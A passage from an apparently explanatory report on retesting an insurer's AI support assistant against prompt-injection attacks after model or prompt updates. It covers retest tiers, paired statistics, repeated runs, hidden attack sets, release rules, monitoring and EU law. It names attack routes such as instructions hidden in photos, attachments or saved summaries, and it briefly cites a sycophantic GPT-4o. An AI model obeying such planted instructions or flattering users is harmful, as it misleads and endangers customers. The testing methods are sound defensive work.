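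| Runs | 30 on each version |
| History | 6 successes in 20 tries when found |

Testing only one wording of an attack is too narrow. In metamorphic testing, which the survey is about, a tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect some property of the output, then checks that the property stayed the same. The insurer could translate the planted note or move it to an email attachment and apply the same pass condition.

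### Which changes call for a retest

Zhou would rerun the test suite whenever the model, provider, prompt templates or ranking of search results changes, or after a major update to the documents. The insurer should also rerun it after changes to its tools, filters or serving settings.

Changes to serving settings are easy to forget because the model is supposedly the same. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested models from Meta and Mistral after changes that make them cheaper to run. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on about 20,000 benchmark questions fell from 57% to 18% after its weights were compressed to 4 bits each. The researchers suspect a bug in the serving software, because the same compressed model did much better in another program. They didn't test refusals, but a model this badly damaged might not keep its safeguards.

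Running everything after every edit would be slow, so Zhou suggests tiers. A new provider or a wider purpose would trigger the full suite and new red teaming, while a minor prompt edit might need only part of the suite. The Grok incidents are a reason to be stricter about prompts, since a few lines of instructions were enough to change that system's behaviour badly. The insurer could use these tiers:

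| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New model, provider or fine-tuned version | Whole suite, hidden cases and a new attack search |
| System prompt | Whole suite |
| Documents or search settings | Permission checks, leak tests and every case that uses retrieval |
| New tool, or wider permissions for an old one | Updated map, direct tests of the tool and a new search on every route to it |
| Filter or threshold | All attacks and harmless requests, through the complete system |
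| Serving software, hardware or number format | A repeated sample, then the whole suite if the results differ |
| Unexplained alarm from a monitor | Whole suite |

A retrained model belongs in the first row even if the training data stayed the same, because fine-tuning runs vary.

### Comparing two versions on 400 cases

Suppose the insurer's suite has 400 attack cases, and each version either passes or fails each one.

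| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 366 | 14 | 380 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 376 | 24 | 400 |

The failure rate has risen from 5% to 6%. The new version fails 14 of the 380 cases the old version passed, a negative flip rate of 3.7%.

McNemar's exact test can show whether the overall rise is more than chance. It ignores cases where both versions had the same result, leaving 14 new failures and 10 repairs. If neither version were better overall, each of these 24 cases would be equally likely to be a failure or a repair, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least 14 new failures would be

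P(X ≥ 14) = [C(24,14) + C(24,15) + ... + C(24,24)] / 2^24 ≈ 0.27

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 24. Doubling this, to include results equally lopsided in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.54. Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided figure, 0.27, because they only want to know whether a model got worse. Neither figure is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. With 24 changed cases, the one-sided test would need at least 17 new failures to reach it.

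A rough 95% interval for the change in the failure rate runs from a fall of 1.4 percentage points to a rise of 3.4, so the results don't establish that the two versions are equally secure.

Comparing two versions case by case reveals more than comparing their total scores. Kübler and colleagues found that one change to the serving settings of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced accuracy by only 0.79 points. A paired test, which compares the results case by case, gave a p-value of about 0.00002. A test that treated the two scores as independent would have obscured the difference.

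The insurer still has to inspect all 14 new failures, because the test only compares the number of new failures with the number of repairs. One of the 14 might let a stranger read a customer's claim, and ten repairs elsewhere wouldn't prevent that.

The failures may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose 10 of the 14 involve instructions hidden in photographs, and none of the repairs do. The one-sided p-value for that group is 1/2^10, or about 0.001. Multiplying by eight, because the insurer checked eight groups, raises it to only 0.008. *CASPER* (2026) supports judging regressions by groups of related cases, as a middle way between single cases and an overall rate. The insurer should choose its groups beforehand, perhaps one for each interaction point, because anyone can find a pattern by regrouping the failures later.

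### Why each case needs repeated runs

Some of the 24 changed results may be due to chance. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model with the same command at temperature zero, 1.3% of its benchmark answers changed between right and wrong. Different hardware or serving software raised that to as much as 2.8%. At those rates, a suite of 400 tests would show about 5 to 11 changed results even if the model were the same. Attack results may vary more than benchmark answers, especially at higher temperatures.

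Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on both versions. With one run on each, it has a 9% chance of looking like a new failure and a 9% chance of looking like a repair. Ten runs would miss the attack 35% of the time, and 30 runs would miss it 4% of the time. The insurer could run each attack 30 times on each version and count a case as failed if at least one run is a confirmed success for the attacker. It could then fill in the same table of 400 cases. For harmless requests, it might allow one failure in 30.

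The attacks also need to be rerun on the old version. Attacks enter the suite because they succeeded at least once, sometimes by luck, so many would succeed less often if repeated against the same model. If the insurer compared the new version's results with those original successes, it would credit the update with a drop in successful attacks that would have happened anyway.

Testing 400 cases 30 times on two versions takes 24,000 runs. To save effort, Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the set but kept 86% to 89% of the questions whose results changed in two later comparisons. The insurer could use a shortened suite for routine changes to its serving software. It shouldn't drop the other cases altogether, because the most damaging attack may be one that has never worked.

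### How a suite stops being informative

Developers can make a test case pass without removing the weakness behind it, for example by adding the attack's exact wording to a filter or training the model on it. If they do this for every failure, the system will pass the whole suite even though reworded attacks still work.

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) measured a similar effect in software that automatically revises prompts. Accuracy on the test questions reached 95.3% when the software received them as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. In their main experiments, prompts gained an average of 7.9 percentage points on the questions used to select them but only 5.2 on unseen ones. These were ordinary tasks, but a security suite would have the same problem.

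The insurer should therefore keep a hidden set of attacks. Someone outside the development team should run it and report only the totals for each group. If a repair cuts failures from 6% to 1% on the open suite but leaves them at 6% on the hidden set, it has probably fixed little beyond the known cases. The hidden attacks should come from different people or programs, because one narrow fix could block every variation on a single template. Once developers have studied a hidden case, the tester should move it to the open suite and replace it. Testing a hosted model also sends the hidden attacks to the provider, so the insurer should find out whether the provider may train on them.

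Neither set can reveal a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Old attacks may fail on the new version only because they depended on details of the old one, as most did in the Gemma study. The insurer therefore needs to search for new attacks on the new version, with the same attackers and number of tries as in its last search on the old one. Any attacks that succeed then become regression cases.

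### Two proposals for managing updates

Zhou's January 2026 framework is for software in regulated fields such as healthcare and clinical research. It covers six risks: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, breaches of privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. Zhou assigns tests for each risk to the guardrails, to the software that assembles prompts and retrieves documents, or to the surrounding application. Red teamers first explore freely, then turn some of their successful attacks into permanent tests. Zhou also wants responsibilities clearly assigned, for example to separate teams for development and independent validation.

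*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, April 2026) addresses the narrower problem of providers changing hosted models without telling their customers. Under its method, a company first writes "production contracts", measurable rules for acceptable behaviour. It then groups its tests by risk and uses a "compatibility gate" to block an update if any group misses its threshold. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, always produce correctly formatted data, and never write code that breaks a security rule.

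| | Zhou | Chishti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Evidence for safety reviews and audits | Control over changes by a provider |
| Limits | Companies must set their own | Example figures |
| After a failure | Expert review, then acceptance or rollback | Review, then a new prompt, a changed workflow or a fallback |
| Attacks on the model | Red teaming, jailbreaks and injections | None in the trial |
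| Evidence | One illustrative product | A small trial with coding prompts |

Zhou acknowledges that the framework still needs empirical evaluation across organisations. Chishti and colleagues tested theirs, but only on 25 prompts asking for login code, data validation and structured output. They entered the prompts by hand into the web interface for seven Claude models, with three to five runs each, and chose their limits by intuition. Structured output changed the most between models, while the database and login code stayed stable. An overall score could have hidden this difference.

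One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed a test the next day. Chishti and colleagues suggest the provider had changed something without announcing it. With so few runs, random variation could also explain the failure, and the web interface doesn't show the exact version. The trial shows that a small team can write such rules and find differences between models. It provides no evidence on how many harmful updates the gate would stop or how many good ones it would block.

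A limit of zero also means little when each test is run only three to five times. If a provider changes the model behind an existing name, the new version starts answering customers before the insurer can test it, and the insurer then has to decide whether to keep the system running.

Adding Chishti and colleagues' numerical limits to Zhou's broader tests would be useful, but the insurer would have to work out the limits and the number of runs itself.

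### Deciding whether to release

The insurer should write its release rules before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a particular failure. It can base the rules on the harm scores from its map.

| Worst outcome of a new failure | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Lost money, or damage to many customers | One confirmed success blocks the release |
| Damage to one customer | A named manager must accept the risk in writing and set a date for the repair |
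| Embarrassment | The group's failure rate may rise by at most 2 percentage points |
| Refusal of a harmless request | The refusal rate may rise by at most 1 percentage point |

These limits are only examples. The insurer also has to consider the risk of keeping the old version, which fails 20 of the 400 cases. If one of the ten repairs fixes a serious leak and the 14 new failures are all minor, the new version may be safer. If both versions have a serious flaw, the insurer can switch off the affected tool until somebody repairs it. Expert testers should be able to delay a release even when the numbers look good, since OpenAI's testers had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release.

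A staged release limits the damage from anything the tests missed. Zhou suggests starting with a shadow deployment, like the one described earlier for filters. The insurer would need to give the new version simulated tools to keep it from opening duplicate tickets. A limited release comes next, with the conditions for stopping it agreed in advance.

Small release stages are a poor way to find rare faults. If the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day and 1% go to the new version, a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has an 18% chance of occurring in the first day's 200 conversations. Reaching a 95% chance would take 15 days. Attackers may not turn up during the trial, so a trial without incidents can't replace attack testing.

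To roll back quickly, the insurer should save each approved combination of model version, prompt, search index, tools and filters, and practise restoring it. Restoring only one part could create an untested combination. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the insurer needs another fallback, such as turning off automatic email replies. A rollback also does not remove anything the faulty version wrote. If an attacker planted an instruction in a customer's saved summary, the restored version could still read it, so staff should check or delete summaries saved while the faulty version was running.

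### What live monitoring adds

Monitoring after release can detect unannounced changes and attacks that the testers didn't think of. The insurer could set alerts for a canary in an outgoing email, a blocked request for someone else's claim, a ticket with new payment details, or a sudden change in the refusal rate. Any real attack that succeeds should become a regression case.

The methods are still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants described a lack of trusted standards, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

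Practitioners also lack performance baselines and agreed thresholds for acting on deviations. Suppose the assistant's refusal rate rises from 2% to 3% in a week. The model may have changed, or a storm may have led customers to send unusual claims. Without figures from earlier storms, the insurer can't easily tell which. Rao and colleagues also report that gradual declines in performance are hard to detect, partly because companies rarely have correct answers to check live replies against.

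Logs are often scattered across systems. An attack on the insurer might begin in the mail system, pass through the claims tool and end in the ticket queue, leaving a harmless-looking entry in each. Giving every request one identifier that all three systems record would let staff reconstruct the attack. But detailed logs contain customers' private information, so monitoring can create a privacy risk. Some practitioners were also unsure where to report a model's misbehaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability.

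The report collects practitioners' experiences and published work, so it identifies common difficulties but doesn't measure how often monitoring misses an attack.

### Legal duties after a change

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be reassessed after a major change, but this duty doesn't apply yet. High-risk is a legal category that includes certain uses in employment, education and access to essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system that has already had a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, needs another after a "substantial modification". According to the Commission's *Recital 128*, a new operating system or software architecture can count if it may affect compliance, and so can a new purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning after release are exempt if the provider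 specified them at the first assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. The new dates for the high-risk rules are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

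A company that modifies someone else's system could eventually have duties beyond retesting it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose modification makes a system high-risk may legally become its provider. That might happen if the insurer adapted its support assistant to screen job applicants.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI, and that developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cybersecurity. Neither rule specifically requires the insurer to repeat its attack tests after a routine update. But a prompt edit could accidentally remove the notice to customers, so the suite should include a test for it. EU laws on data protection and on financial firms' computer systems may also require testing.

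Rao and colleagues cite the continuous monitoring requirements for US federal agencies in M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It concerns the government's own use of AI, so it wouldn't cover a private insurer's support assistant. An American insurer would need to check which federal, state and industry rules apply to its business.
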